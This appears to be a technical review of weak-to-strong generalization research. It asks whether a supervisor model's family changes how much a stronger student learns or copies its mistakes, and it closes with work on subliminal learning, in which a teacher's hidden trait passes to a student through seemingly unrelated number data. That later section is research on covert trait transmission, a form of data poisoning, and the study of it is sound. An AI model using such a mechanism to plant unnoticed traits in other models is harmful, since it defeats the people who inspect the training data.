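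A similar problem affects the higher ceiling of 89.2%, which Goel and colleagues present as the accuracy a student could reach by making full use of its supervisor's complementary knowledge. This figure counts a question as correct if either model got it right, so a student could reach it only by picking the right model every time they disagreed. Replacing the supervisor with a coin toss would raise the figure to $86.3 + 13.7/2 \approx 93\%$, because random guesses would be correct on half of the ceiling model's mistakes. A student can't learn anything from random guesses, so the combined score overstates what a student could learn.

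The real supervisors did much worse than a coin flip on those questions. They were right on only $2.9/13.7$, or 21%, of the questions that the ceiling model missed, compared with 79% of questions overall. Even with mostly cross-family pairs, the supervisor also missed about four in five of the questions that the student would get wrong after training on correct labels. Some of these questions may just be hard or have faulty answer keys, but whatever the cause, weak labels could rarely correct the student's mistakes.

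### The comparison is between tasks

Goel and colleagues plotted similarity against gain across tasks, with a separate line for each pair of models. For a given pair, gains were larger on tasks where the two models made less similar mistakes. They add in an appendix that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs on the same task.

A pair's lineage is the same on all 15 tasks. The pretraining histories of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, for example, don't change between science questions and film reviews. Lineage therefore can't explain why a pair gains more on one task than on another, unless its effect differs between tasks. Tasks also differ in difficulty, in the reliability of their answer keys and in how much the student already knows about them, and any of these could affect both similarity and gain.

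A correlation across tasks between supervisor similarity and gain doesn't mean that choosing a less similar supervisor for a given task would help. Hospitals with more doctors might have sicker patients on average because they treat more serious cases, but removing doctors wouldn't make those patients healthier. Among supervisors on a single task, the correlation may be reversed or absent.

The experiment allows the more useful comparison because every student had four supervisors on every task. But similarity varies little between them, which makes an effect hard to detect, and CAPA itself is imprecise. In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so 1,000 validation questions would give an interval about 0.13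 wide. Real differences between supervisors on one task could easily be smaller than that.

Xue and colleagues varied the supervisor of Qwen-7B, which came closer to a comparison within tasks. They compared internal features instead of mistakes and measured error instead of gain, so this was not a replication. Their result also still leaves unclear what similarity adds once accuracy is held fixed.

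### Same-family and cross-family pairs

The appendix gives the student's accuracy on the four types of test question for every pair, averaged over the 15 tasks. Goel and colleagues did not compare the pairs by family, but their figures make that comparison possible. Each cell in the table below gives the student's accuracy when only the supervisor was right, followed by its accuracy when only the ceiling model was right. Same-family pairs are in bold.

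| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | **45.2 / 71.0** | 34.9 / 75.0 | 40.1 / 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.1 / 69.4 | **36.9 / 73.3** | 39.6 / 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 / 71.0 | 36.2 / 77.2 | **41.7 / 73.4** |
| phi-2 | 50.2 / 67.9 | 44.2 / 71.1 | 44.2 / 69.0 |

On questions that only the supervisor got right, the averages are:

- Same-family: $(45.2 + 36.9 + 41.7)/3 = 41.3\%$
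- Cross-family without phi-2: $(34.9 + 40.1 + 47.1 + 39.6 + 46.2 + 36.2)/6 = 40.7\%$
- Cross-family with phi-2: $(244.1 + 50.2 + 44.2 + 44.2)/9 = 42.5\%$

In the last line, 244.1 is the sum of the six figures in the line above. On questions that only the ceiling model got right, they are:

- Same-family: $(71.0 + 73.3 + 73.4)/3 = 72.6\%$
- Cross-family without phi-2: $(75.0 + 72.3 + 69.4 + 72.1 + 71.0 + 77.2)/6 = 72.8\%$
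- Cross-family with phi-2: $(437.0 + 67.9 + 71.1 + 69.0)/9 = 71.7\%$

The differences are at most 1.3 points, and both change direction when phi-2 is left out. The comparison without phi-2 is fairer because each of its three supervisors and three students appears in one same-family pair and two cross-family pairs. An unusually good supervisor, or a student unusually quick to follow labels, therefore affects both averages equally. Phi-2 has no student from its own family, so anything unusual about it affects only the cross-family average.

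For all three students, phi-2 was the supervisor that produced the highest accuracy when only the supervisor was right and the lowest when only the ceiling model was right. The students followed its labels more closely than any other supervisor's on these test questions, although phi-2 came from a different developer than any of them. With phi-2 excluded, accuracy on questions that only the supervisor got right varied more with the choice of student than with whether the student and supervisor shared a family. Gemma 2 9B averaged 46.2% on these questions and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 36.0%, while same-family and cross-family pairs differed by 0.6 points.

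The second set of averages is direct evidence about simulatable errors. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling model gets right, a student that answers incorrectly has given the supervisor's answer. Leaving out phi-2, same-family students therefore repeated 27.4% of these mistakes and cross-family students repeated 27.2%. If shared pretraining made a supervisor's mistakes much easier to learn, the same-family figure should have been clearly higher.

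The appendix has the same breakdown for the training questions, where the student had seen the weak labels. The averages again leave out phi-2.

| Student's accuracy on training questions | Same-family | Cross-family |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor right | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Only the ceiling model right | 55.1% | 56.1% |

Here, same-family students followed their supervisors slightly more often, both when the labels were right and when they were wrong. The theory of simulatable errors would predict this direction, but the differences are only 2 points and 1 point and come from just three same-family pairs. In the second row, the individual students also differ. Gemma 2 9B copied fewer mistakes from its own family's supervisor than from either of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B copied more, and Qwen2.5 7B copied more from its own than from the Gemma supervisor but fewer than from the Llama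 supervisor.

The Llama pair is also the most closely related of the three, because the supervisor is a pruned version of the student. On the training questions, Llama 3.1 8B copied 47.6% of Llama 3.2 3B's avoidable mistakes, compared with an average of 42.3% for the Gemma and Qwen supervisors. But the Gemma and Qwen students also copied more mistakes from Llama 3.2 3B than from any other supervisor, so most of the difference seems to come from that supervisor's labels rather than from shared pretraining. On test questions, Llama 3.1 8B copied slightly fewer mistakes from Llama 3.2 3B than from the other two supervisors.

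### What accuracy on selected questions leaves out

These accuracies on selected questions can't be converted into gains for each pair, because a pair's gain also depends on how many questions fall into each group. The appendix doesn't report those numbers by pair.

This matters because shared errors would mainly affect the size of the groups. If Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had learned many of the same falsehoods, the supervisor would rarely be right where the ceiling model was wrong, leaving fewer questions on which it could contribute complementary knowledge. The student might still learn from those questions at the usual rate, and its accuracy on them would look normal. Two supervisor-student pairs could therefore have identical rows in the table but very different gains.

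The selected questions also differ from pair to pair. A more accurate supervisor makes fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder for the student to avoid. Averaging over every combination of three supervisors and three students partly corrects for this, but not for differences specific to one pair.

So the reanalysis shows no sign that students copy many more mistakes from related supervisors, but it can't rule out that students have less to learn from those supervisors.

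### Supervisors left out of the analysis

Goel and colleagues originally tested three more supervisors: SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. On some tasks, the three were less accurate than the starting student, and training on their labels made the student worse. The researchers removed all three from the analysis, along with HellaSwag, a task on which both weak and strong models often scored below 60%.

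Removing supervisors because of negative gains probably made the correlation look stronger. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time can't have an error consistency above 0.55 with a student that starts at 80%. Such pairs would have fairly low similarity and a negative gain, contrary to the general pattern. They show that a supervisor must have useful knowledge as well as make different mistakes from the student. Two of the nine excluded pairs were same-family, so removing them also left fewer related pairs to compare.

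The appendix is inconsistent about which Llama supervisor remained. Its list of models includes Llama 3.2 1B, but according to a later passage this model was dropped, and the results for each pair list Llama 3.2 3B instead. The final analysis therefore probably used the 3B model. Both are Llama models, so the mistake doesn't change which pairs are same-family.

### Cause and later work

In the abstract of the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Goel and colleagues write that complementary knowledge plays "a crucial role" in weak-to-strong gains. But in discussing the paper's limitations, they describe the link between similarity and gain only as a correlation. They say that establishing a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

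No direct replication of the correlation appears to have been published by the end of 2026. Li and Cai cite the correlation as evidence that a supervisor's value depends on more than its accuracy, and their own simulations support this. They ranked artificial supervisors by accuracy and by how well a student learned from them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open whether real models show the same effect.

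Their theory also suggests that CAPA may measure the wrong kind of similarity. CAPA compares the two models' mistakes before weak-to-strong training, whereas the theory concerns simulatable errors, meaning supervisor errors that the student can learn to imitate. A student could share few of its supervisor's mistakes at first and still learn most of them during finetuning, or share many and lose them.

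## Training runs that pair models from different families

The figures Goel and colleagues published for their 12 pairs don't show how much each student gained. Several other experiments include the final score of a student whose supervisor came from another family, and two of them also gave the same student a supervisor from its own family. Neither showed a consistent advantage for related or unrelated supervisors. In both, the supervisors differed in accuracy as well as family.

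### Early cross-family pairs

In their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested a cross-family pair on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student was a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a 2021 method for learning from unlabeled images. AlexNet classified about 57% of the test photographs correctly. The student reached 64% after training on AlexNet's labels and 75% after training on correct labels, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.4.

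The two networks have different architectures and training objectives, and are nine years apart. However, both learned from ImageNet photographs, AlexNet with the labels and DINO without them. Burns and colleagues did not compare AlexNet with a supervisor from the student's own family.

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) reused this pair but retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time, which produced supervisors with the same underlying features but different accuracies. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the supervisor's accuracy dropped. Every supervisor had the same relationship to the student, so a difference in PGR between two families could come entirely from a difference in supervisor accuracy.

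EleutherAI extended the cross-family test to language models, and Llama 3 8B beat its Qwen1.5 0.5B supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for a gain. The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The student has 16 times as many weights as its supervisor, and the two models have different developers, tokenizers and training corpora, so weak-to-strong gains don't require a common family. But EleutherAI didn't try a small Llama supervisor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared family would have made the gain larger or smaller.

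### Qwen and Llama supervising each other

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) has a more balanced design, pairing each of two supervisors with each of two students. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the students were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, all instruction-tuned. The task was to write helpful answers to open-ended requests, so the supervisors provided written answers instead of yes-or-no labels.

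The paper introduces a method called ConG, which has four steps:

1. Train the weak model on pairs of better and worse answers, using a technique called direct preference optimization (DPO). Keep a copy of the model from before this training.
2. Generate answers with the weak model, choosing at each position the token with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \alpha\log p_{\text{after}}$$

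3. Finetune the strong student on these answers.
4. Have the student write its own answers, then use DPO to train it to prefer the weak model's answers to its own.

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the weak model gives to a token before and after preference training. The formula's first term favours tokens that this training made more likely, which exaggerates what the weak model learned from it. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. Both probabilities come from the weak model, so the method works even if the student has a different tokenizer.

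A GPT-4 model compared the students' answers with those of a fixed reference model on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Each score below is the average of four win rates, two adjusted for answer length or style. There was no strong ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated. WSPO is an earlier method that trains the student to reproduce the change that preference training made in the weak model.

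| Training | Qwen student, Qwen supervisor | Qwen student, Llama supervisor | Llama student, Llama supervisor | Llama student, Qwen supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Plain finetuning | 23.4 | 23.4 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| Confidence term | 25.3 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 25.3 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| ConG, first three steps | 48.0 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| ConG, all steps | 52.7 | 51.7 | 41.6 | 42.8 |

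The researchers describe the cross-family scores as roughly 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than the same-family ones. That fits the Qwen student, which scored 1.0 lower with the Llama supervisor, but the Llama student scored 1.2 higher with the Qwen supervisor. The researchers give the Llama student's cross-family score as 42.1 in their discussion, but the four win rates in their table average 42.8. Both figures are above its same-family score of 41.6.

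Both students did better with the Qwen supervisor, probably because it was the better model. After preference training, its own four win rates averaged 37.8, compared with 31.3 for the Llama supervisor. Each supervisor and each student appears in one same-family pair and one cross-family pair, so averaging the pairs of each kind largely cancels these differences in quality:

- Same-family: $(52.7 + 41.6)/2 = 47.15$
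- Cross-family: $(51.7 + 42.8)/2 = 47.25$

The difference of 0.1 is negligible, since the reported uncertainty on a single Arena-Hard win rate is more than 2 points. The same calculation for the other four training methods gives cross-family averages 0.05 to 0.15 higher. If sharing a family had any effect in this experiment, it was too small to detect.

The models in the cross-family pairs were somewhat related, however. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored the candidate answers used to build both supervisors' preference data, so the Qwen supervisor learned its preferences partly from a relative of the Llama student. The experiment also differs from the standard one in that plain finetuning on the weak models' answers made both students much worse than before training.

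### GPT-2 and Qwen supervising the same student

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) stayed closer to the original setup, using GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-14B on three of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. The tasks were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (questions that require common sense about a short text). The student's ceilings on them were 93.4%, 89.9% and 89.7%, respectively.

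| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR | PGR with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

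Which supervisor looks better depends on the measure. The student was always more accurate with the Qwen supervisor, by 9 to 15 points. With plain finetuning, the student's gain over its supervisor was larger with GPT-2 than with Qwen-1.8B on SciQ (13.2 points versus 4.3) and CosmosQA (4.8 versus 2.2), but smaller on BoolQ. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was almost the same for both supervisors on SciQ and CosmosQA, and higher with Qwen on BoolQ.

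The training method also changes the comparison. The confidence term widened Qwen's lead on BoolQ and put GPT-2 ahead on CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues also tested their own method, which replaces a weak label with the student's answer when that answer is probably correct. With this method, the Qwen pair had a higher PGR on all three tasks.

GPT-2 is older and smaller than Qwen-1.8B, and its accuracy was 12 to 19 points lower. If PGR falls as supervisor accuracy falls for Qwen-14B, as it did in Liu and Alahi's image experiment, the equal PGRs on two tasks would suggest that GPT-2's labels had some advantage that offset its lower accuracy, perhaps because its errors were harder to copy. Checking this would require supervising Qwen-14B with Qwen models that are only as accurate as GPT-2.

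### A cross-family pair with filtered labels

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained students only on the weak labels most likely to be right. A small network estimated each label's chance of being right from the supervisor's internal activity. In nearly all their pairs, both models came from the same series, either OLMo 2 or Qwen3, but in one experiment Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

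The supervisor scored 43.5%. The student scored 45.8% before training and 51.7% after training on correct answers. Training on unfiltered weak labels lowered the student's score to 43.0%, while training on filtered labels raised it to 51.1%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) with filtered labels was $(51.08-43.52)/(51.72-43.52)$, or 0.92.

In a same-family math experiment, unfiltered labels were much more useful. Labels from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B from 18.9% to 26.0% on problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, and correct answers raised it to 27.4%. The problems, the students and the supervisors' accuracy also differed between the two experiments, so this contrast can't be attributed to family. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, which can improve Qwen models at math even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose a Llama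 student for the MATH experiment partly to rule out that explanation for their results.

The same-family results also vary a lot between families. On general-knowledge questions, training on unfiltered weak labels gave OLMo 2 13B 12% of the improvement it got from correct labels, and gave Qwen3-14B 87%. Each student's supervisor was the smallest model in its own series. Such differences could easily hide an effect of relatedness in comparisons where the student changes.

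### Related and unrelated teachers in distillation

Two other 2026 studies compare related and unrelated teachers in on-policy distillation, where the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. The teacher is usually the stronger model, so these aren't weak-to-strong experiments, but they show how a teacher's origin can matter.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student that learned math from a teacher of the same origin also approached that teacher's performance in science and coding. When the teacher had a different origin, the student's improvement carried over much less to other subjects. A related supervisor could therefore influence a student in ways that a test on the training task would miss. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers have mostly tested cross-family students only on the task they were trained for.

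*CompassOPD* (2026) compares two teachers for Qwen3-4B, one from the Qwen3 series and a "cross-family" one from Qwen3.5. Alibaba made both series, so other researchers might count all three models as one family. The study also found that Qwen3.5-0.8B and a 35B model from the same series would push the student in the same direction at about 70% of token positions. A small model can thus provide much of the same training signal as a far larger model from its series. That comparison involves only Qwen3.5 teachers, so it doesn't show whether small models from other families would match the 35B model's direction less often.

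### What else changes with the family

A supervisor from another family usually differs in accuracy and size too. Even if two supervisors are equally accurate, a small model that was finetuned thoroughly may make different mistakes from a large one that was finetuned very little. The small model may lack knowledge that the task requires, while the large one may not have learned what the task is. A student might correct one kind of mistake more easily than the other.

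The supervisors' confidence can differ as well. EleutherAI and Lang and colleagues both trained students on soft labels, which are the supervisor's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers. Imagine ten questions that look alike to the student, all with the correct answer "yes". Two supervisors get the same four right and the same six wrong:

- One is confident when right and hesitant when wrong. It gives "yes" 90% on the four and 40% on the six, an average of 60%.
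- The other always gives its chosen answer 75%. It therefore gives "yes" 75% on the four and 25% on the six, an average of 45%.

A student that can't tell the questions apart will learn the average. It will get all ten right with the first supervisor and all ten wrong with the second, although both supervisors gave the same answers. Developers train their models differently, so confidence could easily vary between families.

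A different tokenizer could matter when the supervisor writes whole answers, as in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, because tokenizers affect how well a model handles numbers, code or rare words. A related supervisor may also write in a style to which the student already assigns high probability, so the student would have less to learn about style and could learn more from the content.

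Models may also have seen the test questions in pretraining. BoolQ and CosmosQA appeared after GPT-2, so GPT-2 can't have learned their answer keys then, but the Qwen models could have. If Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B had memorised some of the same answers, the supervisor's labels would be more accurate on questions the student could already answer. An unrelated supervisor from the same period might have memorised the same benchmark too, so pairing models from different families doesn't always avoid this problem.

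### A design that would isolate lineage

To isolate lineage, researchers could keep the student and task fixed and use several equally accurate supervisors that share progressively less with the student:

| Supervisor | What it shares with the student |
|---|---|
| Pruned from the student and then distilled from it | Inherited weights, data and design |
| Pretrained separately on the student's corpus | Data, tokenizer and architecture |
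| Pretrained on the same corpus with another design | Data |
| Pretrained on another corpus with the student's design | Tokenizer and architecture |
| Pretrained on another corpus with another design | None of these |

Researchers could match the supervisors' accuracy by varying how many labelled examples each receives. They would also need to match confidence, either by rescaling the probabilities or by using plain yes-or-no labels. Each row of the table would need several separately pretrained models, because a single supervisor may have peculiarities unrelated to its lineage. Recording how many of the supervisor's avoidable mistakes each student copied, as well as PGR, would be useful.

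Even if supervisors were matched on accuracy, shared pretraining could still have a large effect on the student. Li and Cai proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a student that trains only a final layer on fixed features can have a squared error that exceeds what it would have with correct labels by anything from zero to the supervisor's entire error.

The experiment would need a large test set. Suppose the supervisors are 75% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. A difference of 0.1 in PGR is then only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. If exactly one of two students is right on 10% of $n$ test questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$. This is 1.0 point with 1,000 questions and 0.45 points with 5,000, not counting random variation between training runs.

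As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a weak-to-strong experiment that pairs models from different families. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, came closest, although they studied distillation during pretraining. They trained a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, which varied in size and amount of training text. The student learned from both the real next token and the teacher's probabilities.

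Three of the teachers predicted text about equally well, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). The last three columns show how much each one improved the student compared with training without a teacher.

| Teacher size | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Similar text | Other kinds of text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 300 billion | 12.5 | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
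| 1.7B | 50 billion | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 8.0B | 10 billion | 12.8 | +0.3% | +1.6% | +0.9% |

On other kinds of text, the small teacher with long training helped nearly three times as much as the large one with short training. Teachers of similar quality can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. But Lu and Liu pretrained all these models on the same dataset with the same general architecture, so the differences reflect size and length of training rather than family.

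Anyone who has some correct labels can choose a supervisor by training a student on each supervisor's labels and comparing the results, without knowing why one supervisor works better. Li and Cai showed that, for the students their theory covers, the number of correct labels needed depends on how many supervisors are compared, not on the size of the student's representation.

### How a cross-family penalty could fit the theory

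The variance theory of Dong and colleagues predicts that, other things being equal, a student gains more from a supervisor it has less in common with. The balanced comparison between Qwen and Llama shows no such advantage. This doesn't rule out the theory, because students could do slightly worse with supervisors from other families if those supervisors were a little less accurate.

Suppose a related supervisor has an error of 0.20, with 60% of it in the student's feature space, and an unrelated one has an error of 0.22, with 55% in that space. By the projection argument, the student keeps only those parts, provided that it can represent the task:

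- Related: $0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.120$
- Unrelated: $0.22 \times 0.55 = 0.121$

The unrelated supervisor's errors are harder for the student to copy, as the theory predicts, but its slightly larger total error cancels the benefit. The student would recover 45% of the gap with the unrelated supervisor and 40% with the related one, but its final error would be almost the same with either.

The assumed difference between 60% and 55% is small because changing families may have little effect. Models from different developers still show most of the error overlap found within a family, and a large student may be able to represent both supervisors' errors about equally well. An unrelated supervisor may also lack features the student needs from it. Xue and colleagues' theory associates such gaps with larger losses, which could offset any benefit from errors that are harder to copy.

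A stronger test of the variance theory would compare two supervisors that have the same accuracy and confidence, and whose mistakes come mainly from noise in their training labels. If the supervisor more closely related to the student still produced the larger gain, the theory's prediction would be wrong for those models. No cross-family experiment so far meets these conditions.

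## Experiments that vary what teacher and student share from pretraining

No weak-to-strong experiment has isolated lineage, but research on a related phenomenon, subliminal learning, has come much closer. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. The teacher corresponds to the supervisor, although it may be as capable as the student or more so. Because the trait is easy to measure, researchers can change one component of lineage at a time and see how much of the trait the student still picks up.

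### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, closely followed their procedure:

1. They gave a chat model a standing instruction to love a particular animal, such as owls. This model was the teacher.
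2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of whole numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers below 1,000.
3. They finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on 30,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked this student about its favourite animal.

The students named the teacher's animal much more often than before, and almost every time with Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B. Transfer through numbers largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

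A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes also learns something nobody meant to teach it. If this kind of copying requires the two models to share an origin, experiments that take both from the same model family might overstate how many mistakes a student would copy from a human.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the dependence on a common origin. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the student takes a single small training step. For squared error, the argument has four steps:

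1. Both models start at weights $\theta_0$. Training on the trait moves the teacher a small distance $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$.
2. On an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, this move changes the teacher's output by about $Jd$. The matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so $Jd$ is also the difference between the two models' outputs. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
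4. The inner product of the student's move with the teacher's is

$$d \cdot \eta J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless training on the trait did not change the teacher's outputs on the unrelated inputs. If $d$ was a training step towards the trait, the student also moves towards the trait.

A student that starts from different weights than the teacher has a different matrix, $J'$. Even if the two models' outputs were initially the same, the inner product would become $\eta\,(J'd)\cdot(Jd)$, which can be negative. If the networks differ in size, $d$ isn't a possible change to the student's weights. The theorem thus gives a sufficient condition for transfer but doesn't prove that the condition is necessary.

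The theorem doesn't cover long training runs either. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it guarantees only that the first step points the right way, and later steps may not. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many steps. They used a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

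Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, when guessing would give 10%. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition, but 78% of them pointed slightly towards it. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component, accuracy fell to 10%, so the effect of the theorem's mechanism can add up over a whole training run.

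Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed the same kind of experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and called shared starting weights a strict prerequisite. This requirement may be specific to the digit network, whose extra outputs have no meaning except what the starting weights happen to give them. Separately trained language models learn to use words and numbers in similar ways, so they could have enough in common for some transfer without shared starting weights.

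### Changing one component at a time

Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with base models, mainly Pythia-160M. They made each teacher by finetuning a base model on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the target animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of its continuations. A control student trained on numbers generated by the same base model without the animal preference.

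They measured the probability that a student assigned to the target animal on 50 new sentence openings. Before training, this probability was about 1% or less in the 160M models. Transfer is the increase over the matched control, in percentage points.

For each pair of models, they tried about ten teachers and at least 30 settings for the student's training. Many settings produced no effect, so an average could have hidden real transfer in the others. They therefore counted exceedances, which are runs where the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did for the same two models and animal.

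To find out how many exceedances chance would produce, they compared runs with the same pair of models and the same student settings. If the teacher's preference had no effect, any of these runs could have been the control, so they picked the control at random 20,000 times and recounted the exceedances each time. The third column below gives the share that only 5% of these recounts exceeded.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Chance level | Median increase in those runs |
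|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 2% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 6% | 3.4 |
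| Both different | 37% | 5% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and designs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But the medians include only runs that beat every control. When starting weights and data order both differed, 81% of runs failed to beat every control, and half of the remaining runs gained less than a percentage point.

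The 16% and 19% for Pythia are not directly comparable, because the second figure comes from more student settings and a different mix of animals. For the dog preference alone, the ranking reverses, with 28% for a shared data order and 14% when only the corpus is shared. Average transfer did not differ significantly between these two conditions in matched comparisons. Shared starting weights, however, raised average transfer of the dog preference in Pythia by about 8 points compared with a shared data order.

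Using the same finished model for teacher and student made a much larger difference than either. For the dog preference, transfer averaged 38 points higher within one model than between models that shared only their starting weights. In OLMo, shared starting weights gave no detectable advantage once the corpora differed. Perhaps a common starting point helps only if later training keeps the models close together.

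An error in the released PolyPythia models shows how easily models can diverge even when they share early weights and data order. Three of the 160M models were supposed to have their own starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that all three had exactly the weights of Pythia-160M after the first step. They also had its data order, so they should have been near copies of it. Only the optimizer, which keeps a running record of past updates, seems to have retained any trace of their original weights. Yet transfer among these models and Pythia-160M was much worse than within one model, and by the end of training their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of models trained in a different order. Tang and colleagues had to pretrain new models with different starting weights for their comparison.

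### Small teachers and larger students

Weak-to-strong pairs differ in size, so the different-size row is a better guide to them than the same-model row. Tang and colleagues also give separate results for each direction. In the table below, the same-family pair is Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and the cross-family pair is Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. All the results are for the dog preference.

| Teacher to student | Training text | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
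|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M | Same, in the same order | 18% | 0.9 points |
| Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M | Same, in a different order | 20% | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M to OLMo-1B | Different corpora | 16% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M | Same, in the same order | 31% | 3.6 |
| Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M | Same, in a different order | 11% | 4.0 |
| OLMo-1B to Pythia-160M | Different corpora | 11% | 4.3 |

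When the teacher was the smaller model, sharing a family with the student made little difference to transfer. Students from the teacher's family beat the controls slightly more often, but the OLMo students that beat the controls had larger gains. OLMo models generally start with a higher probability for the target animal, so the same increase is a smaller relative change for them. A shared data order had no significant effect in this direction, but it increased transfer from the larger Pythia model to the smaller one.

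### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

A list of numbers gives the student only the tokens that the teacher chose. Tang and colleagues also trained students on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. To make the teacher, they finetuned a base model on about 8,000 synthetic documents that treated one animal, such as the bear, as everyone's favourite. The student continued excerpts from the Pile, and training moved its probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. They filtered out text that mentioned the animal.

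In this setting, pairs in which the teacher and student were the same model had no consistent advantage. For two of the animals, ten versions of Pythia-160M taught one another in all 100 combinations. Every student ended above its control, whether or not it shared starting weights or data order with its teacher.

The preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the average increase was at least 2 percentage points and clearly above zero. The four exceptions all had a teacher with at least a billion weights and Pythia-160M as the student. As the teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B about as well as to a copy of itself.

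In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student took on more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model. The largest differences were about 30 points, when AMD's OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. In 5 of the 13 pairs, this happened even though the teacher from the other base model had a weaker preference than the student's same-model teacher.

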